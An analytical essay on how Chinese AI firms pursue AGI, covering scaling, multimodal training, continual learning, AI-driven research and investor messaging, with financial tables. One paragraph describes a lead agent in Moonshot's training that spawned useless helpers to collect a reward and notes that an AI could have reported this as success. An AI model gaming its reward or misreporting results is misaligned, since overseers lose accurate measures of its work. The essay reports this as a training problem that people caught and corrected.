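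A proper experiment would change one thing at a time. A company could train models with, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 billion activated parameters on the same text, with the same architecture, tuning the optimizer's settings separately for each size. It would keep one copy of each pretrained model unchanged and give another copy the same reinforcement learning. Then it would test all eight on new tasks that no developer had seen, including some that need judgement and have no automatic check. It would have to compare the models twice, once with an equal number of practice attempts and once with equal computation, because each attempt takes more computation with a larger model.

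Before training the largest model, they should use the three smaller ones to predict its loss and its success on the tasks, as DeepSeek's researchers did for loss in 2024. If the largest model did much worse than predicted, and better data or settings did not close the gap, that would be real evidence of a wall. If it did as well as predicted but cost far more than the improvement could earn, Tang's doubt would be justified, and Liang would still be right that there was no wall.

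It might not be possible to separate the effect of size from the effect of training. If reinforcement learning added 5 points to the smallest model and 15 to the largest, the extra 10 would come from the combination. A company that cut back on either would then gain less from the other, and the best size for its next model would depend on how much reinforcement learning it could do afterwards.

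## What scale leaves out: continual learning, the physical world and self-improvement

To reach AGI, all five companies would do more than enlarge today's models, but they differ on which additions are essential and which can wait.

| Company | What it would add to scale | How far it had got by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Continual learning, then models that develop their successors, then robots | Promising ideas, but no working method of continual learning when Liang spoke in May |
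| Moonshot AI | Very long context, teams of agents, training on text and images together | All three in released models |
| Alibaba | Raw data from the physical world, learning from use, self-improvement | A month of autonomous self-improvement, all of it on computers |
| Zhipu AI | Memory and continual learning, combined senses, self-criticism, new architectures | Its clearest gains came from more reinforcement learning |
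| StepFun | One model that both understands and generates, then a world model | A flagship that interprets images, with no announced ability to generate them |

### Do models need images and the physical world?

Liang Wenfeng's case for leaving multimodality until later is mostly about how to do research. If he is right, researchers should be able to demonstrate a good method of continual learning on text alone.

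In Momentum Works' translation, one unsatisfied investor points out that evolution took billions of years to produce a species that could speak, whereas AI started with language. The investor asks whether AI will eventually have to go back and learn the physical part. Liang agreed that DeepSeek would end up working on the physical world, but because people need physical help. He did not concede that a model needs physical experience to think.

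The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because language models can learn from text and evolution could not. That text was written by people with bodies and contains some of what they learned from the world. StepFun and Alibaba argue that too much is missing from it.

Lin Junyang gave a good example of what may be missing when he discussed Qwen's vision work at the January summit. According to ChinaTalk, he said models could make out finer details than he could with his poor eyesight, yet had trouble telling left from right or front from back. One possible reason is that people seldom write down which way someone in a photograph is facing, because anyone looking at the photograph can see it.

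Moonshot's test results for *Kimi K2.5* have a similar gap. The model scored 84.2 percent on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, but only 36.5 percent on BabyVision, which tests visual skills that small children have. The best BabyVision score among the other models compared was 49.7 percent, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A model can probably solve many visual mathematics problems by turning the picture into words and reasoning about the words, but this helps much less with following a tangled line across a page.

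So models do seem to miss some things about the visible world when they learn only from language. This is compatible with Liang's position, since he accepts that a model without multimodality cannot do some tasks. To refute him, one would have to show that training on images makes a model better at problems that contain no images.

### Moonshot's experiments with text and images

Moonshot tested something close to this. The usual practice had been to train a language model nearly to completion and then add a large dose of images. Moonshot compared that with two earlier starts, keeping the total amounts of text and image data the same:

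| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training completed before images | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Images as a share of tokens after that | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Visual knowledge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Visual reasoning | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

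Images made up a tenth of all the tokens in every run, so only the timing differed. In the late-start run, for example, they were half of the tokens in the last fifth of training. The early start beat the late one on all six measures, by 4.8 points on visual reasoning but only 0.7 on text reasoning, where the middle schedule narrowly did best.

All three runs included images, so the comparison can't show whether training on images improves a model's reasoning about text. The late schedule may have done worse because suddenly adding many images disrupted a nearly finished model. K2.5 also didn't follow the schedule that performed best. Moonshot took a nearly complete K2, which had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, and trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, so the images arrived about halfway through the model's total training.

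A second experiment bears more directly on Liang's view. Moonshot gave the model reinforcement learning on tasks that require sight, such as counting objects, reading charts and solving science problems that depend on diagrams. It then retested the model on three text-only benchmarks. The model's score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning; from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and from 56.7 to 58.9 on LongBench v2, which tests the understanding of long documents.

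The GPQA gain is only about four of the test's 198 questions. MMLU-Pro has around 12,000 questions, so a rise of 1.7 points there is unlikely to be luck. But some of the visual tasks were mathematics and science problems, and practising those may improve a model's reasoning even without diagrams. Moonshot suggests that the visual training made the model more certain when extracting structured information, which could also explain the gains. To separate the effect of visual input from that of extra practice, Moonshot would need to compare the model with a copy given the same amount of extra reinforcement learning on text, and it reports no such comparison alongside these scores.

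There is better evidence that ability carries over from text to images. Before the reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on text examples alone, some of which showed how to use a programming tool. The model could then examine pictures by writing code, for instance to measure an object by counting its pixels. In preliminary tests, adding visual examples at this stage made the results much worse, possibly because good ones were scarce. This fits Liang's view fairly well, because if a model that has seen images in pretraining can learn to work with them from written examples, much of the skill must come from language.

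Moonshot's web announcement of *Kimi K2.5* makes the bolder claim that at scale, text and vision "improve in unison". K2.5 scored 31.5 percent on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, while the earlier K2 Thinking scored 23.9. But K2.5 had also been trained on 15 trillion more tokens, many of them text. Alibaba had a more modest goal. Lin said he did not expect vision to raise a model's intelligence dramatically and mainly wanted it to stop making models "dumber", as it often had. By January, Qwen's vision model was roughly level with its 235-billion-parameter language model.

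This evidence does not refute Liang's claim that sight does not raise the upper limit on reasoning, although a small benefit is quite possible. His reason for waiting is less convincing, because adding images now takes little extra compute. Moonshot reports that its multimodal training ran at 90 percent of the efficiency of text-only training.

A company could settle this by training pairs of models at several sizes, with the same amount of computation for both models in a pair. One would be trained only on text, and the other on text and video. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning on text and be tested on new problems written only in words. If the models trained on video did better, and their lead grew with size, Liang would be wrong. If they had no lead, sight would be a component, as he says.

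Eddie Wu's argument for raw physical data needs a different test, because it concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. One could give one model a factory's sensor records and an identical model the engineers' reports on the same period, then ask both to predict the effects of changes nobody has tried. Wu would be right if the model with the raw records predicted better. If both did badly, that would favour Lin's view that AI has to run experiments.

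### Can long context replace continual learning?

Liang wants models that keep learning after training. The obvious way to do this is to keep adjusting their parameters, but that can cause catastrophic forgetting, one of the weaknesses Zhang Peng saw in current algorithms. The same parameters serve many purposes, so an adjustment that teaches a model a company's accounting rules may make it worse at French.

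Let g_new be the gradient of the error on the new material and g_old the gradient of the error on something the model already knows. Training takes a small step of size η against g_new, which changes the old error by approximately:

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The old error falls if the two gradients point in similar directions, making their product positive, and rises if they conflict, making it negative. Conflicts do little lasting harm in pretraining, because French and accounting both keep appearing in the data and later batches repair the damage. A model learning on the job may see no French for months. A company can mix old material into the new training, but then it has to keep paying to retrain the model on what it already knew.

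Yang Zhilin's answer is to leave the parameters alone and put the new information in the context, so that nothing is overwritten. The context this requires is no longer implausibly long. If Liang's new employee hears 150 words a minute, eight hours a day, for two months (40 working days), that comes to 2.9 million words, or nearly 4 million tokens. Kimi K3's window of a million tokens would hold about ten of those days. Lin said in January that Qwen had reached several million tokens internally, though he thought even that might not be enough.

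Using such a context is harder than filling it. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are difficult to find on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6 percent without context management. It scored 74.9 percent when the software used Discard-all, which deletes the accumulated record of searches and lets the model continue. With the work split among a team of agents, the score was 78.4 percent. K2.5 may have run out of room in its 256,000-token window, or the old material may have interfered with its work. In either case, the improvement from discarding the record counts against the idea that an assistant should keep everything.

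Researchers have also made progress on changing the parameters. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that new facts activated unusually strongly. They compared this method with ordinary training, which updates all the parameters, and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added ones. After the model learned the new facts, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 89 percent with ordinary training, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with the sparse method.

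That is a great improvement, but an employee learns something every day. If each new batch of facts lowered the model's remaining score by another 11 percent, it would have less than a third of its old score after ten batches. The same arithmetic applies to Wu's prediction, in the speech Geopolitechs published, that every interaction will act as fine-tuning.

*RL's Razor*, also from 2025, by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than imitating examples, even when both bring a model to the same level on the new task. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, so the model can learn the task with a smaller change in its behaviour. Moonshot's visual experiment fits this finding, since training on images did not noticeably lower the model's text scores.

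Shenfeld and colleagues went further in January 2026 with *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their method shows a model a worked example in its context, then trains the same model to respond as it did with the example, but without seeing it. One model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. Context and continual learning therefore look less like alternatives, because a model could take in the day's events through its context and later move the useful part into its parameters.

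Learning several skills in a laboratory is still far from learning during two months in an office, where nobody has prepared the examples and some of what the model is told is wrong. Four months after that paper, Liang still said nobody in the world had a method that really worked.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent thinks the self-learning that people are waiting for has already begun. On the January panel, he said that it was less a problem of method than of data and tasks. A chatbot that adapts to its user, a coding agent that gets to know a company's documents and a system that teaches itself organic chemistry are learning in different ways and may need different solutions. He pointed to Cursor, a maker of programming software, which retrained its models every few hours on the latest user data. This is learning after release, but Cursor pools many users' experience to improve a shared product, which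 is not quite what Liang means by an employee who gets to know one office.

Yao also asked what a new self-learning system would have to do before anyone believed in it, and suggested that the lack of an answer was the biggest problem. For Liang's purposes, a company could test such a system by giving two copies of a model the same job for six months. Both would have a very long context and their own notes, but only one could update its parameters. The company would compare their monthly errors and cost per task, and retest their general abilities at the end. If the fixed model kept up at a similar cost, long context would have solved the problem, and Yang would be right. If it stopped improving while the other continued to improve and forgot nothing important, continual learning would be the separate step that Liang describes.

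Context and notes currently seem likely to cover much of what Liang's example requires, but they seem less promising for skills that come only with practice. ChinaTalk describes a far stronger thesis, that automated learning leads inevitably to general intelligence.

### Does AI speed up researchers or replace them?

One of DeepSeek's investors spoke of continual learning and recursive self-improvement as if they were the same thing. They are different, because a model that cannot learn on the job might still design a better successor.

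Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max did some of this in its month of autonomous work, without a breakthrough in continual learning as far as Alibaba has disclosed. Liang put self-improvement after continual learning in his roadmap, but self-improvement may come first.

How much this matters depends on whether AI is helping researchers or replacing them. Suppose AI takes over a share p of the time that research requires and does that part k times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by:

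1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, research goes about five times as fast. Even if that 90 percent took no time at all, research could go at most ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 10 percent. Human time stops limiting the pace only when AI does all the work. The supply of chips may then limit it instead, since an experiment takes just as long to run when an AI system proposes it.

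The share of code an AI writes is a poor guide to p. Yao told the panel in January that Claude had written 95 percent of the code for "the Claude project itself". Yet Anthropic estimated, in figures published in September 2026, that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26 percent, under human supervision, by August. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which might overrate Claude's contribution, and leading a piece of work doesn't mean doing all of it. Even so, the rise is very steep for six months.

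The Chinese companies have described their progress on particular tasks, so one can't compare it with that figure. At DeepSeek, Liang said that AI was useful only when it worked together with people. He expected it to help rebuild Nvidia's software ecosystem for other chips, because AI could now write much of the code, but this work was unfinished. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. If the company's AI could replace researchers, DeepSeek would presumably have used it for that job first.

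Moonshot discloses more in *Kimi K2.5*. It used K2, K2 Thinking and specialized internal models to write candidate answers for K2.5's fine-tuning, and people and automatic checks helped select and verify the data. It also used K2 to judge K2.5's solutions to visual puzzles. Successful attempts from visual reinforcement learning became examples for further training, in what Moonshot calls a self-improving data pipeline. So each model helps substantially in producing the next, but people designed the process.

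K2.5 also scored 63.5 percent on a version of PaperBench in which models write the code for published machine-learning papers. That was level with GPT-5.2 and well above DeepSeek-V3.2's 47.1, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.9. Writing this code is valuable help for a researcher, but other people have already come up with the papers' ideas and shown that they work. This version of the test also grades the code without checking that it reproduces the papers' results.

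Moonshot's work on teams of agents shows what people still contributed. The company wanted a lead agent to divide tasks among others, but in training such an agent tends to do everything itself. Rewarding it for creating helpers corrects this, but it may then create many helpers with nothing useful to do. An AI system told to maximize the number of helpers could have reported this as a success, so a person had to notice that the number no longer measured what the company wanted. Moonshot added a reward for finished subtasks and gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero, so that only the quality of the result counted.

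METR's disappointing results with AI-designed tests suggest that this kind of judgement is probably the largest part of what remains. Qwen3.8-Max's month-long task was easier in this respect because it was scored on an existing index. Liang told his investors that AI already had enough taste and intuition, but his example was essay writing, which demands less taste than choosing which experiment should get the next thousand chips.

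A fair trial would compare people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone, giving each group the same chips, starting model and three months. Independent testers would then compare the resulting models on tasks that none of the groups had seen. If only the mixed group did well, AI would be speeding researchers up. If AI alone matched the mixed group, it would have replaced the researchers, at least for research of that length. To find out whether the improvements build on each other, the testers would have to repeat the trial with the winning model as the researcher and no extra chips, and see whether the next improvement was larger.

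## What the companies tell investors

In February 2024 Overseas Unicorn asked Moonshot's Yang Zhilin whether an AI company should tell a story about pursuing AGI, as OpenAI did, or about becoming a "super app". In ChinaTalk's translation, he replied that the way a company tells its story "depends on investors' mindsets", but that the more important question for Moonshot was how the two goals relate. He said AGI and products "are both goals in themselves", neither of them a means to the other. Without this second part, his answer would sound like an admission that companies talk about AGI to raise money.

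Yang also said he wanted both AGI and an app because data on what people prefer is scarce and indispensable, so a company that doesn't care enough about its users may never reach AGI. He expected user data to one day drive progress more than bigger base models do. This is a real argument, but it is also convenient, because a founder who accepts it can truthfully pitch AGI to one investor and the app to another. Yang had a reason to want both pitches available, since he was speaking to a publication owned by an investment firm.

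### The case that AGI talk is fundraising

A sceptic would start with how badly these companies need money. Zhipu's accounts are public (figures in millions of yuan):

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57 | 125 | 312 | 724 |
| Research and development | 84 | 529 | 2,195 | 3,180 |
| Loss for the year | 144 | 788 | 2,958 | 4,718 |

In 2024 Zhipu spent seven yuan on research for every yuan of revenue. According to its December 2025 prospectus, it burned about 327 million yuan a month in the first half of that year. In October it had 8.9 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and bank facilities, which would last a little over two years at that rate. Investors from earlier rounds also held redemption rights, a claim to get their money back that ended only when the company listed, so Zhipu had to count their stakes as debt until then. By mid-2025 it owed 6.2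 billion yuan more than it owned.

Private money was also hard to find. Robyn Mak wrote in a January 2026 Reuters Breakingviews column that Zhipu and its rival MiniMax would once have seemed too immature for the stock market. She blamed the retreat of foreign investors, especially Americans, and a government preference for funding "hard tech" such as semiconductors. Zhipu had also been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025, so US rules barred Americans from buying its shares until they traded publicly. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* shows that by July 2026 Zhipu could offer new shares to large American institutions.

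The prices investors have paid are hard to explain by current sales. In June 2026 Jiang and Chen put Zhipu's market value at $95 billion, nearly 900 times its 2025 revenue. A month later Moonshot was finishing a funding round that might value it at more than $30 billion, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). That was about 100 times its annual recurring revenue, which is its current subscription-like income projected over a year.

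The prospect of AGI can justify such prices even to an investor who doubts it will happen. Suppose the investor gives a company a 1 percent chance of building AGI and thinks the company would then be worth $10 trillion. That chance is worth $100 billion, before discounting for risk and the years of waiting. None of the five companies has committed to both a date and a test for AGI, so investors can't tell from a quarterly report whether a company is behind schedule.

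This is strong evidence that talking about AGI helps the companies raise money. If they talked about it mainly to investors, or dropped the claim in documents for which they are legally liable, it would also be strong evidence that raising money is their only reason for doing so.

### Zhipu's prospectus and its leaders' speeches

Zhipu allows the most direct comparison between speeches and statements to investors because it has published a prospectus, and misleading buyers in a prospectus has legal consequences that an optimistic speech usually doesn't. The prospectus gives the same goal as the speeches, describing Zhipu as founded in 2019 on the "bold idea" of pursuing AGI in China. Zhipu's law firm, Linklaters (2026), also called AGI the company's "ultimate goal" when it announced its part in the listing.

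The planned use of the money also fits. Zhipu expected net proceeds of HK$4.17 billion, according to Qi's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale*. It set aside 70 percent for research on general-purpose models, and 10 percent each for its online platform, for partnerships and investments, and for working capital. The research share would have paid for less than a year of research at the 2025 rate. Zhipu has since planned a second listing, in Shanghai, with 12 billion yuan reserved for its general-purpose models. But "general-purpose models" includes the models Zhipu already sells, so the allocation shows a commitment to research, though not how much of that research is about AGI.

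The prospectus and the speeches differ more in how they describe what is missing. At the January summit, Tang Jie listed abilities that models still lack, such as lasting memory and a critical view of their own work. In the prospectus, Zhipu says that a machine needs three human faculties to think like a person: deep thinking, cognition and tool use. It then lists its existing reasoning models under deep thinking, its image and video models under cognition, and its agents under tool use. A reader could easily conclude that Zhipu had already built most of what it needed.

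Zhipu's risk factors give a very different impression. The company warns that it cannot assure investors that it or any competitor will ever achieve AGI, and that the necessary breakthroughs may prove "exceptionally difficult or unattainable". It adds that if progress stalls, the commercial benefits may not justify what it has spent. It also says it cannot guarantee that it will reach the last two of its five stages, which it calls self-perception and consciousness.

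A company can issue these warnings and still believe that AGI is achievable. Lawyers include every risk they can think of, and in the same passage Zhipu says that it shares the industry's belief that continued research will ultimately lead to AGI. But the company's certainty clearly varies with its audience. In Geopolitechs' translation, Zhang Peng told the founder of the investment site Xueqiu that AGI could "in all likelihood" be achieved if people defined it sensibly, and that the real question was how long it would take. In July 2026 Tang told his staff that anything short of the summit was failure, though the prospectus describes that goal as possibly unattainable.

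Zhipu also presents its competitive position differently to investors. Two months after Tang questioned at the summit whether China was catching up with the United States, the company, under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, told shareholders in its results that it had secured its place in the "global top tier" and enjoyed a "sustained generational leadership" that gave it pricing power. The two positions can be reconciled, because the company was mostly comparing itself with other open and Chinese models, but the results gave shareholders little indication of Tang's concern.

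In the same results Zhipu described itself as an intelligent laboratory driven by "the faith in AGI" and offered shareholders a formula:

AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale

Zhipu's formula for "AGI commercial value" has two factors: how capable its best model is and how much people use it. Zhipu gives no unit for the first, so nobody can calculate the result. Nothing in the formula depends on AGI. A company that sells an ordinary chatbot would also have some "AGI commercial value", and would have more of it after selling more tokens, so the term here describes current sales. Nearly three-quarters of Zhipu's 2025 revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, which is a more conventional business than the formula suggests.

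In January 2026 Zhipu sold about 8.5 percent of itself for $560 million. In July it offered 19.8 million new shares, about 4 percent of the company, for around $4 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering*. The lowest price in the range was more than 13 times the January price. Talk of AGI can't explain the rise by itself, because Zhipu was talking about AGI just as much in January. Better models, fast-growing revenue and general enthusiasm for Chinese AI shares probably explain more of it.

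### Moonshot and StepFun before their listings

By early December 2026, Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek had no public prospectus to compare with their leaders' speeches. According to Osawa, Moonshot had filed confidentially, which lets a company keep its documents private early in the review. The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* reports that the company planned to raise about $3 billion. Moonshot declined to comment.

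Press reports of what Moonshot told its investors in 2026 are mostly about revenue. People familiar with the plans said the company thought it was the right time to go public because annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million in June, up from $200 million in April. It had been preparing for the listing before it released Kimi K3. These accounts are second-hand and surely incomplete, and Yang may have talked about AGI at length in the same meetings. Still, investors who were about to sell shares to the public seem to have wanted to hear about revenue.

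Yang had also changed his mind about the stock market. In January, when Moonshot had just raised more than $500 million and had over 10 billion yuan in cash, he thought private markets were more efficient for AI start-ups, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). By July he was asking shareholders to approve a listing. According to Ruberry, Moonshot planned to list in Shanghai as well partly because it needed cash and partly because companies were queuing to list in Hong Kong. The reversal is weak evidence about his belief in AGI, because training models as large as K3 is expensive and Zhipu had shown how much the public would pay.

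StepFun's language changed in a similar way. Jiang Daxin spoke confidently about AGI in 2025, but by late 2026, as the company prepared for its own listing, he was talking about selling finished work to financial firms. This fits Yang's remark quite well, though a sceptic might have expected more AGI talk as the biggest sale of shares approached. Venture investors can wait years for one of their companies to become enormous, while someone buying shares in a public offering will see results every six months. If founders adapt to this, they will talk mostly about AGI while their company has little revenue, and less about it once they have something else to report.

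Zhipu is an exception. It announced a renewed push towards AGI in mid-2026, while its revenue was growing very quickly.

### Alibaba's earnings calls and the Apsara speech

Alibaba can fund its AI work from its other businesses instead of funding rounds, but Eddie Wu has to persuade shareholders to let him spend that money on data centres. On an earnings call in February 2025, before the Apsara speech, he told analysts that AGI was the primary aim of Alibaba's AI work. His reason was that wages account for about half of the world's economic output, so a system that could do people's work would have a vast market.

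Seven months later, at the conference, he kept AGI as a goal but presented it as a step towards superintelligence. He described three stages of development and promised help with medicine, energy and climate. This is consistent with what he had told analysts, which was more about how large the market might be. Alibaba's English account for foreign customers left out AGI. This is some evidence that the company thinks the idea matters more to investors and people in China than to overseas cloud customers, who need to know what they can use now.

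Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had risen 6.3 percent, to HK$169.40, by late morning on the day of the Apsara speech, zhangxinyue reported. The effect of Wu's claims about superintelligence is hard to isolate, because he also announced in the speech that Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had already promised. Investors may have taken that as a sign that customers wanted more computing power. They were also already excited about data centres, because Nvidia had recently pledged to invest $100 billion in OpenAI.

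The rise does show that the ambition didn't scare off shareholders, who might have sold because extra spending leaves less cash for them in the near term. A chief executive who saw the shares rise would have good reason to give a similar speech again, whether or not he believed all of it.

### DeepSeek as the hardest case

Liang Wenfeng's talk of AGI is the hardest of the five leaders' to explain as fundraising, because he stated the goal publicly in 2023 and 2024, when his hedge fund was funding DeepSeek. The Standard describes DeepSeek's 2026 funding round as the reversal of a years-long policy of rejecting outside capital.

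The early interviews rule out the motive sceptics usually have in mind, but they don't show that he had nothing to gain. The 2023 interview appeared in the month his fund named the new company, when he needed to recruit researchers whom larger companies also wanted, and an ambitious goal is useful for recruiting.

DeepSeek finally raised money in June 2026, on unusual terms. Jiang and Chen's source put the round at about 50 billion yuan and the company's value afterwards at about 400 billion yuan, or $59 billion. The Standard's figure of roughly $52 billion is probably the value before the investment, since that is about 350 billion yuan. Liang reportedly supplied 20 billion yuan himself. On these figures, the round bought 12.5 percent of the company, and outsiders paid 30 billion yuan for only 7.5 percent.

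Liang's contribution makes the simplest version of the fundraising theory implausible, because he was the largest buyer of the shares he was promoting. If the story had inflated the price, he would have overpaid along with everyone else. But he was also protecting his control, and a high valuation lets a founder raise outside money while giving up very little of the company. He could want that control for the sake of the research or for its own sake.

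Liang gave the fullest account of his route to AGI at the meeting in May, but he was pitching to investors. As ChinaTalk describes his argument, putting AGI ahead of profit is itself a route to profit. A much more capable model can quickly make a competitor's products obsolete, so a company that builds its business around today's technology may lose that business. Once general intelligence arrives, he argued, making products for consumers and businesses will be easy. He also said that a worthy mission leads to stronger commercial results. He discussed income from business customers in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the year, apparently as a hypothetical figure, and thought further growth could soon bring a net profit and a successful listing.

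One gap in the argument is that if DeepSeek builds AGI and publishes it openly, as Liang said it probably would with its best models, other companies could run the same model and compete on price. Liang thought open models and commercial success were compatible, and DeepSeek does earn money by running its models for customers who could in principle run them themselves. That works as long as DeepSeek's service is cheaper or more convenient. It is much less clear that DeepSeek would capture a large share of the value of AGI, as a price of 400 billion yuan seems to require.

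Some of what DeepSeek's founder told investors was unlikely to attract their money. He had no working method of continual learning and gave no date for AGI. He had considered closing the company's consumer products the year before, and he said the government wouldn't give the company any money if it failed. A founder who only wanted money would probably have left some of this out. But candour can also persuade investors, especially those afraid of missing the next great company, and he had less need to please the others because he could supply two-fifths of the round himself.

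The Chinese investors at the meeting were the first to criticize the pitch, asking how a company devoted to research would build a sustainable business, whether language models could do without physical experience, and above all whether DeepSeek could train on Chinese chips. ChinaTalk found the answer about chips cautiously optimistic but short on specifics. It also suspects that whoever leaked the minutes did not fully trust the plan, though an admirer could also have leaked them. Judging by the transcript, the investors mostly questioned how DeepSeek would carry out its plan, and spent less time on the more basic problem that an investor can't tell whether the search for continual learning is going well.

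After the leak, Liang reportedly paused a second round and put off the listing again. The publicity had made his vision famous, but the minutes also contained a remark that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which no company facing American export controls would want in circulation. That remark is enough to explain his anger. By September DeepSeek was again preparing for a listing, so the pause is better evidence that he dislikes leaks than that he doesn't care about investors' money.

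### Why a useful belief can be sincere

A statement is evidence of belief only to the extent that a person who didn't hold the belief would have been less likely to make it. In terms of odds:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × P(statement if sincere) / P(statement if insincere)

Liang's short early interviews are better evidence of his sincerity than the long investor meeting in 2026. A sincere founder would almost certainly tell investors about AGI, but so would an insincere one, because it helps them raise money. The 2026 pitch therefore barely changes the odds that he is sincere. In 2023 he had no outside investors to impress, so an insincere founder in his position would have had less reason to announce AGI as the goal. As an illustration, if 90 percent of sincere founders and 30 percent of insincere ones would have announced it then, someone who started out thinking Liang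 equally likely to be sincere or not would raise the probability of sincerity from 50 to 75 percent.

AGI talk raises money for founders who believe it too, so the fact that it raises money is not evidence of insincerity. It may even raise more for believers, because investors meet many founders, and one who has thought about a problem for years usually answers questions better than one who has learned a script. If so, investors who reward AGI talk will fund many sincere founders along with some pretenders.

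Believing in AGI also helps a company hire. Zhipu warns in its prospectus that its business may suffer if core scientists leave, and Liang told investors that DeepSeek's researchers choose how to spend about half of their time. Researchers who care about AGI will accept a risky job at a company that shares the goal. They see every day which experiments get the chips, so a founder who was insincere about the goal would find them harder to deceive than investors, who could be misled for years with occasional presentations.

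Talking about AGI is probably less useful with officials than it seems, since the government's "AI+" plan is mostly about applying AI. Chinese chips are a safer subject. Liang spoke of a "historic mission" when discussing efforts to overcome the hardware restrictions, and said he was buying from Huawei mainly to support the domestic industry. In its results, Zhipu also emphasizes independence in computing power and the export of Chinese-made tokens. Both companies can present these as steps towards AGI, so the same plan can satisfy researchers, investors and ministries for different reasons.

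A company can sincerely believe in its goal and still exaggerate. In these documents, the stated goal changes very little between audiences, but the claims about how certain success is and how well the company is doing change a good deal.

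## What the companies spend and give up

Talking about AGI usually costs a company almost nothing, so what it spends and gives up may be a better guide to what it believes. A costly signal is an action that would be expensive for a company that did not hold the belief it professes, such as turning down easy money to protect a research project.

Suppose an action costs c and brings a commercial benefit b whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. If the company thinks the action raises its chance of building AGI by p, and that AGI would be worth V to it, the action makes sense when:

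b + pV > c

If b is larger than c, a company with no interest in AGI would do the same thing, so we can't infer anything about p from the action. If b is smaller, the company must think that p is at least (c − b)/V. But V is so large that this may be a tiny number. A company that gives up 10 billion yuan for a prize it values at 10 trillion needs to believe only that the money improves its chances by 0.1 percentage points. So even a painful sacrifice doesn't show whether a founder expects AGI or just thinks a small chance of it is worth the money.

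Spending on large models is especially hard to interpret as a sign of belief in AGI, because a better model also helps a company sell software and cloud services. The source of the money matters too, since a founder who spends his investors' billions bears little of the cost himself.

### Alibaba's data centres

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years. By the end of June 2026 it had spent 190 billion, which Eddie Wu told analysts was in line with expectations, according to JRJ's *阿里集团CEO吴泳铭：到6月季度末 AI基建投入资金已达1900亿 CapEx预计三年之内回本* (2026). Its capital spending in the next quarter was 50.5 billion. If all of that counts towards the plan, Alibaba had spent about 63 percent of the money in just over half the time, and could halve its quarterly spending and still reach 380 billion on schedule.

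Wu said in September 2025 that Alibaba would commit more than the 380 billion yuan, but TechNode reported no new total. In May 2026 he said Alibaba "will overshoot" it. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Gains on Quarterly Profit Doubling* gives the period as five years, which would make the promise much weaker, since the original plan was for three. If Alibaba kept spending at the September quarter's rate, it would reach about 520 billion yuan by February 2028.

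The table combines figures from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) with figures for the following quarter from *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

| Billions of yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Increase on a year earlier | 75% | 60% |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |
| Operating profit of cloud and chips (adjusted) | 5.6 | 8.8 |
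| Revenue of AI laboratories and applications | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Operating loss of AI laboratories and applications (adjusted) | 13.9 | 10.5 |

Wu describes this spending as a good investment even without AGI. He told analysts in August that at current profit margins it would pay for itself within three years. Alibaba aims for $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. The company attributes the increase in spending mainly to demand, the need for more ordinary processors to run agents, the timing of purchases, and higher prices for chip components, which raise spending without adding computing power. So by Wu's account, b is larger than c.

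Tencent is also spending heavily, though its executives talk much less about AGI than Alibaba's Wu does. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending in the September quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier. Tencent's chief strategy officer said that its cloud business mainly runs existing models for customers. One could not tell from the two companies' capital spending which of them is led by a believer in superintelligence.

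A shortage of cash is also weak evidence that a company believes in AI. Alibaba's free cash flow went from an inflow of 73.9 billion yuan in the year to March 2025 to an outflow of 46.6 billion the following year, a change it attributed to cloud infrastructure and "quick commerce", its rapid-delivery business. A company willing to spend heavily on rapid delivery may also spend heavily on data centres without any special faith in AI.

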